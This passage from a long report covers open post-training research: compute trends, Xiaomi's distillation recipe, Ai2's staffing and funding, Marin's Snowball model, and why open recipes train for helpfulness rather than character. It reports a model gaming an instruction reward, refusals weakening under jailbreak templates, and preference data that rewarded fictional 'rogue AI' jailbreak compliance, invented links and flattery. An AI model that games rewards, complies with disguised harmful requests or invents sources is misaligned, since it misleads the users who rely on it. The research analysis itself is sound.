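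Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash on about 120,000 coding tasks. Its automated system rebuilt old software environments 70% of the time, and its cluster could run more than 10,000 of them at once. The raw material was largely public, much of it bug reports on GitHub, so Xiaomi's advantage was mostly engineering and computing power. Ai2 used its DR-Anything software to address the same shortage for research agents. Hall's organisation has an interest in public funding for open tasks, but the numbers from SWE-bench support the complaint.

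### Computing power

Lambert compares the shrinking access to frontier post-training with the state of base-model training in early 2023. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training rises from 5% to 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026, while base-model training falls from 67% to 7%. Lambert took the figures from a news site, and the latest ones are projections, so the exact shares are uncertain.

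Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure also grew, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You of the research group Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. If total spending grew three- or fourfold a year while the share for post-training rose elevenfold, the two companies' spending on post-training increased roughly 200 to 500 times in less than three years.

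Ai2 works with far less computing power than companies like OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. Ai2 trained the larger Olmo 3 on 1,024 chips, and post-training took about a sixth of the time. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI now use nearly eight times as much computing power on post-training as on base models.

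Much of the increase comes from longer tasks. Lambert cites data from one day of a Microsoft training run, covering a million attempts at problems. The median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took seven minutes. The median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns, in each of which the model acts and receives the result. With eight attempts per problem, as in the GRPO example, one software problem would take more than 12 hours of total running time, though the attempts can run in parallel. Using language models to grade the results takes additional compute.

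### Many specialists distilled into one model

The standard recipe has also changed in a way that favours large organisations. Because training one skill can damage another, Ai2 had to adjust the mix of data for Olmo 3. Xiaomi instead trained a separate model for each area and then combined their skills, a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Lambert and Timbers trace its use as a complete recipe to MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026.

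Xiaomi first fine-tuned a general model on millions of examples. It then made specialist teachers through separate reinforcement learning runs on subjects such as search, coding, mathematics and safety. Finally, the general model became the student. It wrote its own answer to each prompt, and the teacher for that subject scored every token:

A_t = log( P_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) / P_student(y_t | x, y_<t) )

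Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything the student generated before it. A positive score makes the token more likely in future, and a negative score makes it less likely.

In the bakery question, 12 trays hold 8 rolls each, and we can again treat each number as one token. If the student writes "12 × 8 = 96", having given "96" a probability of 0.6 where the teacher would have given it 0.95, the score is log(0.95/0.6), or about 0.46. If the student instead writes "98", with a probability of 0.1 against the teacher's 0.001, the score is about −4.6. In RLVR, the program only marks the answer wrong at the end, whereas here the student gets a strong correction at the token where it went wrong.

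The score, averaged over text the student generates, is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher, so it is highest when the student matches the teacher exactly. Because the student trains on its own text, it gets corrections for its own mistakes, which imitating finished answers can't provide. Xiaomi also added an ordinary reward for correct results, so the student could in principle surpass its teachers.

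These are some of the results from the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

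The student matched or nearly matched its teachers in mathematics and coding. It picked up less than a third of the best teacher's advantage in web research, and its creative writing got worse, so Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every area is too strong.

Other developers soon used more teachers. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, each with 250 billion parameters. Using more teachers takes more computation before distillation, because each teacher needs its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Distillation itself takes no more computation with twelve teachers than with one, because each prompt goes to only one teacher. Solar's developers kept the teachers in ordinary memory and moved each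 onto the graphics processors when needed.

Lambert and Timbers call specialists cheap to make and easy to divide among teams, which is true for a company that has the teams. A university group could seldom train a dozen large specialists to use as teachers. But it could train one and contribute it to someone else's model, which was much harder when a model had to learn all its skills in a single long training run. Not every company uses this recipe, either. Lambert and Timbers found no mention of it for Kimi K2.5, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 used an approach closer to DeepSeek's R1.

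In its report, Xiaomi credits earlier papers for the underlying technique, which trains a student model using a teacher model's scores on the student's own text. One paper came from Google DeepMind in 2023, and a Tsinghua student wrote another with colleagues at Tsinghua and Microsoft. As with RLVR, researchers had published the idea using smaller models before a company showed how well it worked in a full recipe.

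### People and money at Ai2

Much of the case for nonprofit institutes rests on Ai2, and in 2026 it lost many of the people who made Tülu and Olmo. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit".

Later that month, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two of its research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi was a senior author of Self-Instruct and Tülu 3 and had co-led the Olmo project. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Microsoft confirmed that their work included post-training.

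Ai2's main funder was changing its approach at about the same time. The Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen, had funded the institute as a whole. Unnamed people familiar with the situation told GeekWire that Ai2 would now have to propose individual projects, and that the fund was expected to prefer practical uses of AI to open foundation models. The fund replied that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that it was still developing its strategy. The claim about its preferences comes only from the unnamed sources, but Hilf openly questioned whether philanthropic money was best spent trying to keep up with the largest companies.

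Todd Bishop of GeekWire (2026) reported that in November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits for applied work, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change.

Ai2 still has the backing of the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia for a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for scientific research. The project's new computing cluster started work in May. The $152 million is a lot for academic research, though Anthropic spends as much on computing and infrastructure in about a day and a half. Nvidia's backing also makes Ai2's largest open-model project partly dependent on a company, although one that gains when more people train models.

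The institute has kept publishing. Noah Smith, another author of both Self-Instruct and Tülu 3, stayed and leads the $152 million project. Ai2 released DR Tulu 2 and Olmicro in the same week. Olmicro is a set of five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, published with intermediate versions from throughout training so that researchers can start from any of them and test a different recipe. Both releases are small models for research, which fit a nonprofit's budget better than competing with Microsoft would.

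Microsoft hired these people for skills they had shown at a nonprofit, which is good evidence that the achievement was theirs. But their departure also shows that an institute can lose its most experienced team within a few months. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna expected to keep their posts at the University of Washington, so they may continue to train students. The published data and code remain available, but they don't convey the judgement that comes from running hundreds of failed experiments.

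### Snowball and Trillium Labs

Ai2 is no longer the only nonprofit with a complete pipeline. On October 29, 2026, Marin released Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about two billion of its 67 billion parameters to process each token. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how the project trained the base model on ten trillion tokens and built its post-training software from existing open tools. Marin had mostly worked on base models before, and Snowball was its first model to get serious post-training.

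Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. This is Marin's own estimate, made under its published evaluation rules. It puts Snowball level with GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Across all of Marin's tests, Snowball had an average rank of 8.13 among its peers and GPT-OSS 8.93, where lower is better. The difference is not statistically significant, since that would require a gap of 4.14. Snowball is presumably further behind the strongest closed models.

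The team made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball. The released version descends from 14 of these through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference training and model merging. Most versions got worse on at least some tests even when they improved overall. Marin publishes the data, code and decisions behind each version, so others can learn from the failures.

For the first time in the project, people outside Stanford and Open Athena did some of the work. Harshit Varma at Berkeley improved the model's use of the command line, Marianna Nezhurina at the Jülich Supercomputing Center in Germany taught it to correct its mistakes, and Donghyun Lee, also at Berkeley, developed a specialist version for coding. None of them had to train a base model first. Building on a shared model is perhaps the most practical way for university researchers to take part in large projects, provided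 that someone keeps paying for that model.

In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) introduces Trillium Labs, his new nonprofit devoted to post-training. It is another attempt to keep post-training research in the nonprofit sector. It is too new to show whether such a group can raise enough money, but it does show that not everyone who left Ai2 went to a company.

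### Matching the frontier and inventing a method

A one-year lag matters to someone trying to build the best model, but much less to someone inventing a training method. Whether DPO's loss function was right didn't depend on how much computing power Stanford could afford. DPO's inventors tested it only on small models, and it later worked at Meta's scale.

The Stanford team depended on industry. It used comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected, and it used GPT-4 to judge many of the results. But anyone could get these inputs, and the team invented DPO itself. Several companies had more of the same inputs and published nothing like it. Comparable inputs are still easy to get, since researchers can now download much better models than the ones Stanford used.

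A serious weakness of small experiments is that they can hide how much a method is worth. RLVR produced only a small gain in Tülu 3, but DeepSeek soon achieved much more with similar rewards. A university group with Tülu 3's results and no larger model to try might reasonably have dropped the idea. Other small experiments could make a method look better than it turns out to be at scale.

Academics therefore still have what they need to invent methods on small models, but they mostly lack what they need to run a complete frontier recipe. How much this limits them depends on the research question. Lambert's list of neglected questions includes scaling laws for reinforcement learning, which predict what more training will achieve, and nobody can establish those without many expensive runs. The list also includes character training, which Maiya and colleagues studied on models with eight billion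 parameters or fewer.

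## What the open recipes train for: helpfulness, preferences, values and character

The published recipes mostly train for things other than character. People use "alignment" for all of these aims, so it helps to separate helpfulness, preferences, values and character as training targets and compare how a model trained for each might respond to the same awkward request.

### Four targets and one hard request

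Suppose a user writes: "I got the cost figures badly wrong in a report that Priya is presenting tomorrow under her own name. Write her a short, friendly message so that she doesn't check them." If the message works, Priya takes the blame instead of the user.

If the target is doing the task asked, training rewards a short, friendly message that stops Priya from checking, regardless of what happens to her. A program could verify part of this, such as whether the message has fewer than 60 words and doesn't mention the figures.

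When a model is trained to give the answers a judge prefers, what it learns depends on the judge. One contractor might pick the smoothest message, while another might pick an answer that urges the user to admit what they did. The model learns to write whatever judges tend to pick, and the judges don't have to explain their choices.

Training on stated moral values starts from a written rule, such as "Don't help anyone deceive a person who will be hurt by it." Training now rewards an answer that declines to write the message and perhaps offers to draft a confession. To write the rule, developers also have to settle hard cases, such as whether it covers a manager who keeps quiet about layoffs until the announcement, and whether a model with access to the office email should warn Priya itself.

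*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) defines character as a set of stable behavioural dispositions that shape how an agent handles ethically significant situations, such as those with conflicting considerations. A single answer can't show that a disposition is stable, so researchers would have to check whether the model stays honest when the user insists, when the same request is framed as a scene for a novel, and when the model notices the wrong figures on its own while preparing Priya's slides. The character that developers train also includes manner. One model might refuse curtly, while another might acknowledge that the user is frightened and help them tell Priya. A stable character can also be a bad one; the saboteur that Maiya and colleagues trained, for example, might help deceive Priya every time.

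These targets can overlap. If developers put the rule about deception into the judge's instructions, the answer the judge prefers should also follow the rule. To find out what a recipe trains for, one therefore has to look at its data, judging instructions, rewards and tests.

### The data, rewards and tests

*Tülu 3* lists every source of prompts and how many Ai2 took from each. Grouped by purpose, the shares are:

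| Kind of prompt | Fine-tuning (939,344) | Preference pool (about 425,000) | RLVR (about 30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 8% | 50% |
| Coding | 15% | 3% | – |
| General chat | 12% | 37% | – |
| Safety and refusals | 12% | 15% | – |
| Knowledge | 11% | 8% | – |
| Many languages | 11% | 8% | – |
| Exact instructions | 3% | 20% | 50% |

Neither the 8- nor the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on the whole preference pool. No category covers moral values or character, though safety comes closest. Chat makes up a large share of the preference data, where a judge's taste has the most influence, but is absent from the last stage, where programs assign the rewards.

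Olmo 3's data has a similar emphasis, although its reinforcement learning stage includes some chat data, with responses scored by an LLM judge. *Olmo 3* lists its target capabilities as long-context reasoning, function calling, coding, instruction following, general chat and knowledge recall.

Rewards computed by programs suit training a model to do the task asked, but in a very literal sense. In one Tülu 3 experiment with a weak drift penalty, a prompt asked for the length of a pen in centimetres and required the letter e to appear 14 times. The model answered with fourteen e's separated by commas.

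The choice of tests matters as much as the rewards, because Ai2 used test scores to decide which data to keep. Safety is one of the twelve entries in Tülu 3's main suite. Between fine-tuning and the final version, the smaller model's safety score fell by 7.6 points, which lowered the overall average by about 0.6, while its general chat score rose by 22.1 points, which raised the average by 1.8. Anyone choosing a recipe by its average would accept the loss in safety for the gain in chat. None of the tests that Ai2 held back until the end measures safety. The main comparison with other models in *Olmo 3* covers 16 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding, exact instruction-following, knowledge and chat, but none of safety or values.

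One of Tülu 3's tests, TruthfulQA, asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Ai2 sensibly counts it as a test of knowledge, though its name suggests a test of honesty. A model could score perfectly on it and still write the message to Priya.

### What UltraFeedback counts as a good answer

Much open preference data is derived from UltraFeedback, the 2023 dataset behind Zephyr and Tülu 2. For Tülu 3, Ai2 had GPT-4o rate answers using an adapted version of UltraFeedback's guidelines, which have four criteria. Instruction following means meeting the user's goal and restrictions. Helpfulness covers whether an answer is correct, informative and free of padding. Honesty here means only that the model's confidence matches how correct it is. Truthfulness means that the answer doesn't invent facts, contradict the prompt or contradict itself.

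On a literal reading of the guidelines, two answers about Priya might get these illustrative ratings out of 5, and the one with the higher average would become the chosen answer:

| Criterion | Smooth message to Priya | Declines and offers to draft a confession |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 5 | 2 |
| Helpfulness | 5 | 3 |
| Honesty | Not applicable | 3 |
| Truthfulness | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 4.7 | 3.3 |

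The deceptive message wins easily. The honesty criterion doesn't penalise it, because the guidelines exempt creative writing and otherwise cover only confidence. They also treat a refusal as a sign of uncertainty and score it 3, the same as "I don't know". None of the four criteria measures whether an answer would hurt someone.

GPT-4o might not apply the guidelines so literally. OpenAI trained it to decline some requests, so it could give the deceptive message a lower rating anyway. The moral judgement would then come from OpenAI's training, since Ai2 doesn't ask for one in its instructions.

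Ai2 did compare judges by having five models rate the same 10,000 prompts and training a model on each set of ratings. The trained models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3, and Ai2 chose GPT-4o as the judge partly for its price and speed. That was a reasonable choice for the skills in the test suite, but models trained on two judges' ratings could score equally in mathematics even if the judges disagreed about Priya.

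### Refusals as a partial statement of values

Tülu 3's safety data comes from three collections, which all grew out of earlier work by team members. CoCoNot, with about 11,000 prompts, covers requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. Some are unsafe, while others are incomplete, have no determinate answer, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as human. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix each supply 50,000 prompts. They mix plain harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request or try to persuade the model to break its rules. They also include harmless prompts, some of which look dangerous, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

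This data reflects values. The related tests cover risks such as private information, hate speech, defamation, fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and someone had to decide that a good assistant refuses to help with them. The harmless requests that resemble harmful ones reflect the view that needless refusal is also a fault. CoCoNot also touches on character, because it affects how the model responds when people treat the model as a person.

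As a statement of values, though, it is mostly a list of prohibited subjects. It gives the model little guidance on weighing one person's interests against another's when nothing on the list is involved. The request about Priya might count as "misleading information", but it is an ordinary workplace deception, far from disinformation or fraud. Ai2 also did not decide every response itself. For WildGuardMix, it replaced a weaker model's original answers with answers from GPT-4o.

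The safety tests are similarly narrow. All six use a classifier to detect whether the model refused or complied, so an insulting refusal scores as well as a kind one that offers the user an alternative.

Later training also weakened refusals. On Do-Anything-Now, which wraps harmful requests in jailbreak templates, the smaller Tülu 3 model scored 88.3 after fine-tuning, 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 at the end of training. The larger model's score fell from 93.7 to 67.7. On XSTest, which includes many safe requests that sound dangerous, the smaller model's score rose slightly, from 90.4 to 93.3. Some of the change may therefore have been a drop in needless refusals, but most of it was because the models became less resistant to jailbreaks.

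Data with no safety purpose also affected these scores. When Ai2 left out all three safety collections, the fine-tuned model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, still far above the 43.5 of a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on another open dataset. The remaining refusals probably came from other models' answers elsewhere in the mix. When Ai2 instead left out the real conversations from WildChat, the safety score rose to 95.2.

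### Values that nobody wrote down

Those results give good reason to doubt that open recipes leave values unspecified. Preference data always carries values, even if nobody wrote them down, because every preference pair favours one way of behaving over another. The most detailed evidence comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what a model would learn from Ai2's Dolci preference data before training on it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example answers and then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features. Each feature tends to become active for something recognisable, such as an apology or a mention of scripture. The team grouped related features, sorted the preference pairs by topic, and calculated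 for each combination

Δ = (average of u within the topic) − (average of u in all other pairs)

For a single feature, u is 1 if the feature appears only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. For a group of features, u is the average. Suppose that among pairs about crime fiction, refusal phrases appear only in the rejected answer 40% of the time and only in the chosen answer 10% of the time, so the average is −0.3. If the average in all other pairs is 0.05, Δ is −0.35, and the prediction is that DPO will make the model refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the average in the other pairs matters because chosen answers may be longer throughout the dataset, which makes many features more common in them.

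The team then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. These predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (an R² of 0.9). A second version, which sorted pairs by prompt topic, had an R² of only 0.58. Many of its groups contained only about 260 of the 260,000 pairs, so their effects were harder to detect.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that DPO on either Dolci or Tülu 3's preference data improved general performance but made models more willing to answer harmful requests. The researchers traced part of the effect to preference pairs that used a fictional setting to justify a harmful request. In one pair, a "rogue AI" in a world without ethics has to find a drug dealer, and the chosen answer plays along while the rejected one refuses. After training, a model that had previously declined tried to help with a question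 about making a handgun fully automatic, supposedly for a thriller.

The model also learned stranger behaviors. When people asked for resources on sensitive topics, it began to offer many more links, almost all of them invented. It also started to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although its overall tendency to flatter barely changed. One group of pairs rewarded behavior that few people would think to test for. The prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers wrote the scene in vivid detail, and the rejected ones politely declined.

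To check the method, Bhalla and colleagues deliberately trained traits into a model. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts and made new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, so that the preferred answers mentioned goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test prompts. The same procedure instilled the character traits of cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and conflict avoidance.

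The team could also reduce these traits, for example by subtracting a trait's score from the reward during training. Correcting the data removed the loss of safety and kept the gain in performance, but the fixes only partly worked for the invented links and the flattery. Goodfire sells a platform built on these methods, so it has an interest in the results, but Dolci is public and anyone can look up the pairs. Ai2 explained in September 2026 that the researchers needed the individual answers and the intermediate models, which companies usually keep private.

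*Where do LLM values come from* (2026), a separate study from the MATS research programme, supports the finding about safety. It followed the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model through its training, using 43,960 questions that each set two of 265 values against each other. An LLM judge decided which value each answer favoured. The resulting ranking of values changed most during the Instruct model's own fine-tuning, which made the model more cautious, and during DPO, which reversed much of that. Reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because its rewards came from programs. However, many of the 265 values rose and fell with the model's general willingness to refuse, so they are less separate than they sound.

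It may not always be possible to trace a value to particular examples. The MATS researchers found that 1% of a dataset predicted the changes about as well as the whole, which suggests that the values were spread thinly throughout. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), researchers scored 25,000 of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples for their likely effect on various behaviours, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained again. Many behaviours came back even when the training data contained only coding or only reasoning. Their best guess is that fine-tuning puts the model into a general assistant mode and the behaviours come with it. Refusal was the main exception, which may be why Goodfire had more success with safety than with flattery.

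The challenge is therefore right that no preference dataset is neutral. But Ai2 surely didn't intend to reward stories about dead fish or compliance with jailbreaks, so its recipes contain values that nobody chose. Open recipes have already changed models' values and manner, which shows that their methods can do so. These changes were partly accidental, though, so they provide little evidence about whether the same researchers could produce a particular character on purpose.

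### Why character might deserve its own target

MacAskill and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argue that a model's character, beyond its helpfulness and its refusal of dangerous requests, will matter a great deal as AI systems advise leaders and run organisations. They compare such systems to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and didn't report it as an attack. In one of their scenarios, an AI system that manages a company's deliveries notices that a member of a doomsday cult is ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment. A system trained only to do its job does nothing, while one trained to be a good citizen contacts the authorities. MacAskill and Davidson argue that the choice between ethical and obedient AI has large consequences, but they don't insist that AI should be ethical rather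 than obedient.

They also consider the objection that competition may push every company towards whatever character customers want, and that users can override a model's character with instructions or further training. They reply that these pressures still leave companies a lot of room to choose a model's character. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already behave differently, and early models may shape what the public comes to expect. Markets also have little influence on behaviour in rare situations such as a constitutional crisis, because hardly any customers see it. Similarly, an average over twelve benchmarks won't show how a model behaves in a situation that none of them includes.

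Critics replied that "character" is too loose a label. They argued that the essay's definition covers nearly everything an AI system does, so replacing the word with "values" or "goals" would not change the argument. The claim that AI behaviour matters is then trivial, and everyone who trains models already works on it. Yet the essay's examples are familiar human traits such as honesty and obedience, and the critics thought that using them relied on a much stronger assumption, that training on such traits will generalise as people expect. The defence was that "goals" and "utility function" wrongly suggest a system that single-mindedly pursues some outcome, and that very few people think systematically about what an AI system should do when, for instance, someone orders it to build another system with secret loyalties.

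The critics have a point about the definition. If character means all behaviour, then Tülu 3 already trains it, and so does a run that teaches only arithmetic. The word is more useful for traits that are stable across situations, because researchers can test for those. If a model is honest with Priya about her report but deceives her when she frames the request as a scene in a novel, it has learned to be honest only for one kind of prompt.

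The critics also objected that the essay assumes developers can produce the character they aim for. One of the pair conceded that choosing a character is less valuable if alignment is very hard, since the work is useful only if the character developers choose is linked in some predictable way to the one they get.

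## Why open recipes aim at general helpfulness

Before training Tülu 3, Ai2's researchers listed seven skills they wanted the model to have: knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, general chat and safety. They didn't list character. Open teams may have left it out because they were trying to catch up with companies, couldn't measure it, or couldn't afford the data. They may also have been reluctant to choose morals for other people, believed that users should decide a model's values, or worked in a field that rewards other research.

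The reason open recipes aim at general helpfulness affects how well they support the claim that academics can develop alignment training methods. A team that ignored character because it was busy matching Meta might do well at it later, but if nobody knows how to measure character, the next team will have the same difficulty. The teams state only some of these reasons in their publications. The others are guesses about motives, and the best way to test them is to work out what we would expect to see if each were true.

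### Catching up with the companies

If open teams mainly wanted to catch up, we would expect them to have taken their goals from what companies had published. Ai2 did much the same, according to *Tülu 3*, which says the project started by looking for useful skills in which open recipes lagged behind. Earlier open models such as Zephyr and Tülu 2 did well in chat tests but were weaker at mathematics and following exact instructions, which became the two subjects of Tülu 3's reinforcement learning stage.

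Lambert's launch essay, also called *Tülu 3*, is blunter about the goal. When Meta published its Llama 3.1 report, the team set out to beat Meta's finished models. This was ambitious, because Meta had about 200 people working on post-training. It was also a contribution, because none of the top 50 models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had publicly available post-training data by November 2024.

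The same explanation predicts that open teams would neglect methods that companies described only vaguely, and character training fits that prediction. Anthropic had announced that it trained Claude 3 to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Lambert's early 2025 Interconnects essay, *Character training*, quotes an interview in which Amanda Askell of Anthropic outlined the process. Researchers write down a trait, and the model generates questions about it, answers them and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. That is enough for an outsider to attempt a copy, and Maiya and colleagues later built an open version. But Anthropic released no data, code or score to beat with this description.

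Ai2 also followed the companies into long reasoning, building Olmo 3 Think after OpenAI and DeepSeek showed what the method could do. Catching up is therefore a documented reason for the goals of open recipes, and it correctly predicts what open teams did next.

### How chat leaderboards score answers

Open teams can catch up much more easily when they can measure progress numerically. A program can score answers in mathematics and coding, while most open teams relied on MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena or AlpacaEval to score open-ended conversation.

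*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two of these benchmarks. Users strongly preferred assistants to base models, but older multiple-choice tests of knowledge barely distinguished them. The researchers, most of them at Berkeley, therefore set out to measure the preference itself.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. An LLM judge, usually GPT-4, grades the answers. AlpacaEval also uses an LLM judge, and reports how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed reference model. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, votes for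 the better one and then learns which models they were. The site turns these votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, the same kind of statistical model that DPO assumes.

GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. They also padded 23 answers by repeating each answer's list in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each rated 21 of the padded answers above the originals, while GPT-4 did so for only two.

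Developers could therefore raise an AlpacaEval score just by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) explains. A regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form,

P(win) = σ( a + b · d )

where a stands for the model's advantage on that instruction, d is the difference in length, and b measures how much the judge favours length. The corrected win rate is the prediction with d set to zero. If a is 0.3 and the extra length adds 0.5, the model wins σ(0.8), or 69%, of its comparisons before the correction and σ(0.3), or 57%, after it. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

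This made AlpacaEval a better and much cheaper substitute for Arena, but Arena's votes are a poor measure of a model's character because the person who asks the question also picks the winning answer. If a user asked for the message that stops Priya from checking the figures, that user would pick the winner without any input from Priya.

### Could anyone have measured character?

If the lack of a test explains the gap, open teams should have trained only the skills they could measure. *Tülu 3* supports this, since the team had a benchmark for every skill and used the scores to choose its training data.

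But the team also built its own tests, including a new one of exact instructions and one called HREF, which covers 11 everyday tasks such as brainstorming and summarising. For HREF, it obtained reference answers from professional writers, collected human judgments of answers from 16 models, and chose the grading procedure that agreed best with people. That procedure agreed with the human judges 69.4% of the time, while people agreed with each other 67% of the time. A team that could do this could probably have built at least a rough test of whether a model stays honest when a user pushes it to lie, so the lack of one was partly a matter of priorities.

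Other researchers had built many moral tests. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. They found that existing tests mainly check whether a model's answers match human judgments about carefully chosen scenarios, and warned that this may not be enough for models that give moral advice or act on their own. A model can correctly answer that people disapprove of deceiving a colleague and still write the message to Priya. But teams had no accepted test of character that they could use to choose between two data mixtures.

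Companies may have been better placed to notice when training changed a model's manner, because a developer with hundreds of private behavioural tests is more likely to detect such a change. In the 2025 essay, Lambert estimated that leading developers have ten or more detailed internal tests for every well-known public one. This is an outsider's estimate, since he worked at Ai2 at the time. He also thought that most of the internal tests covered skills, and suspected that character was "more of an art" even inside the companies.

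Lambert gave the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI made much more cheerful in February 2025, with more emojis and more references to past conversations. OpenAI documented almost none of the change, and Lambert thought Chatbot Arena couldn't come close to measuring it. OpenAI may have documented so little because it couldn't measure the change precisely either, though Lambert also considered that it was moving too fast to write things down or didn't want rivals to copy the result.

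Lambert wanted to study character himself but was "honestly not sure how to do so yet". The essay defines character training as shaping the manner of a response and not its content, so he meant something narrower than values. Even so, his remark is the most direct evidence that problems with measurement held back open research, because it comes from Tülu 3's lead author about three months after its release.

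Open projects still commonly evaluate models by comparing them. Feuer reported in October 2026 that Marin, besides its standard benchmarks, used a version of Chatbot Arena run by AI agents to look for weaknesses in Snowball.

### What human preference data costs

Ai2 might also have preferred to train on human judgments of character but been unable to afford them. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course, Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at about $500,000. In his launch essay for Tülu 3, he wrote that open groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million.

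Buying data is difficult for reasons besides cost. According to Lambert's textbook, the data may arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer needs a working training pipeline before the first batch to tell the vendor in time what to improve. Teams often throw out much of the early data. Vendors prefer customers with large budgets or famous names, and their standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which defeats much of the purpose for a team that wants to release everything.

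The instructions to labellers, which define what "better" means, are even harder to get because companies normally keep them private. OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy and put it online. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company's model behaves as its labelling instructions intended, and they have few examples to learn from when they write their own.

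If cost were the main obstacle, open teams should have avoided human judgments in general, and they largely did. Lambert says elsewhere in the course that a human comparison costs one to ten dollars. At that price, labelling the 270,000 pairs for the smaller Tülu 3 model would have cost between $270,000 and $2.7 million. An LLM judge, at under a cent per comparison, would have cost less than $2,700.

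But an LLM judge can apply any criterion. Ai2 could have asked GPT-4o whether an answer would hurt someone outside the conversation for almost the same price as asking whether it was informative. The cost of human data explains why Ai2 used a model as the judge and adapted UltraFeedback's existing guidelines, but not why those guidelines reward helpfulness. Cost is a bigger obstacle for a team that wants its model to have different values from those of the judge's developer, because that team may need human data.

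Ai2 also had 1.7 million human moral judgments already, from an earlier project called Delphi, but Tülu 3's list of data sources doesn't include them. Delphi might have given the institute reason to be wary of the whole subject.

### The reception of Delphi

In October 2021 Ai2 put a demo of Delphi online. Visitors typed in a situation and received a moral judgment. *Delphi* (2021) introduced the system, which began as an 11-billion-parameter Google language model. Researchers trained it first on common-sense questions and then on pairs of situations and judgments they had compiled from existing datasets, several of which drew on Reddit posts.

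Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in a later account of the project, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, that Delphi matched crowdworkers' judgments of new situations 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Delphi could also take context into account, judging it wrong to kill a bear, acceptable to kill one to save a child, and wrong to kill one to please a child.

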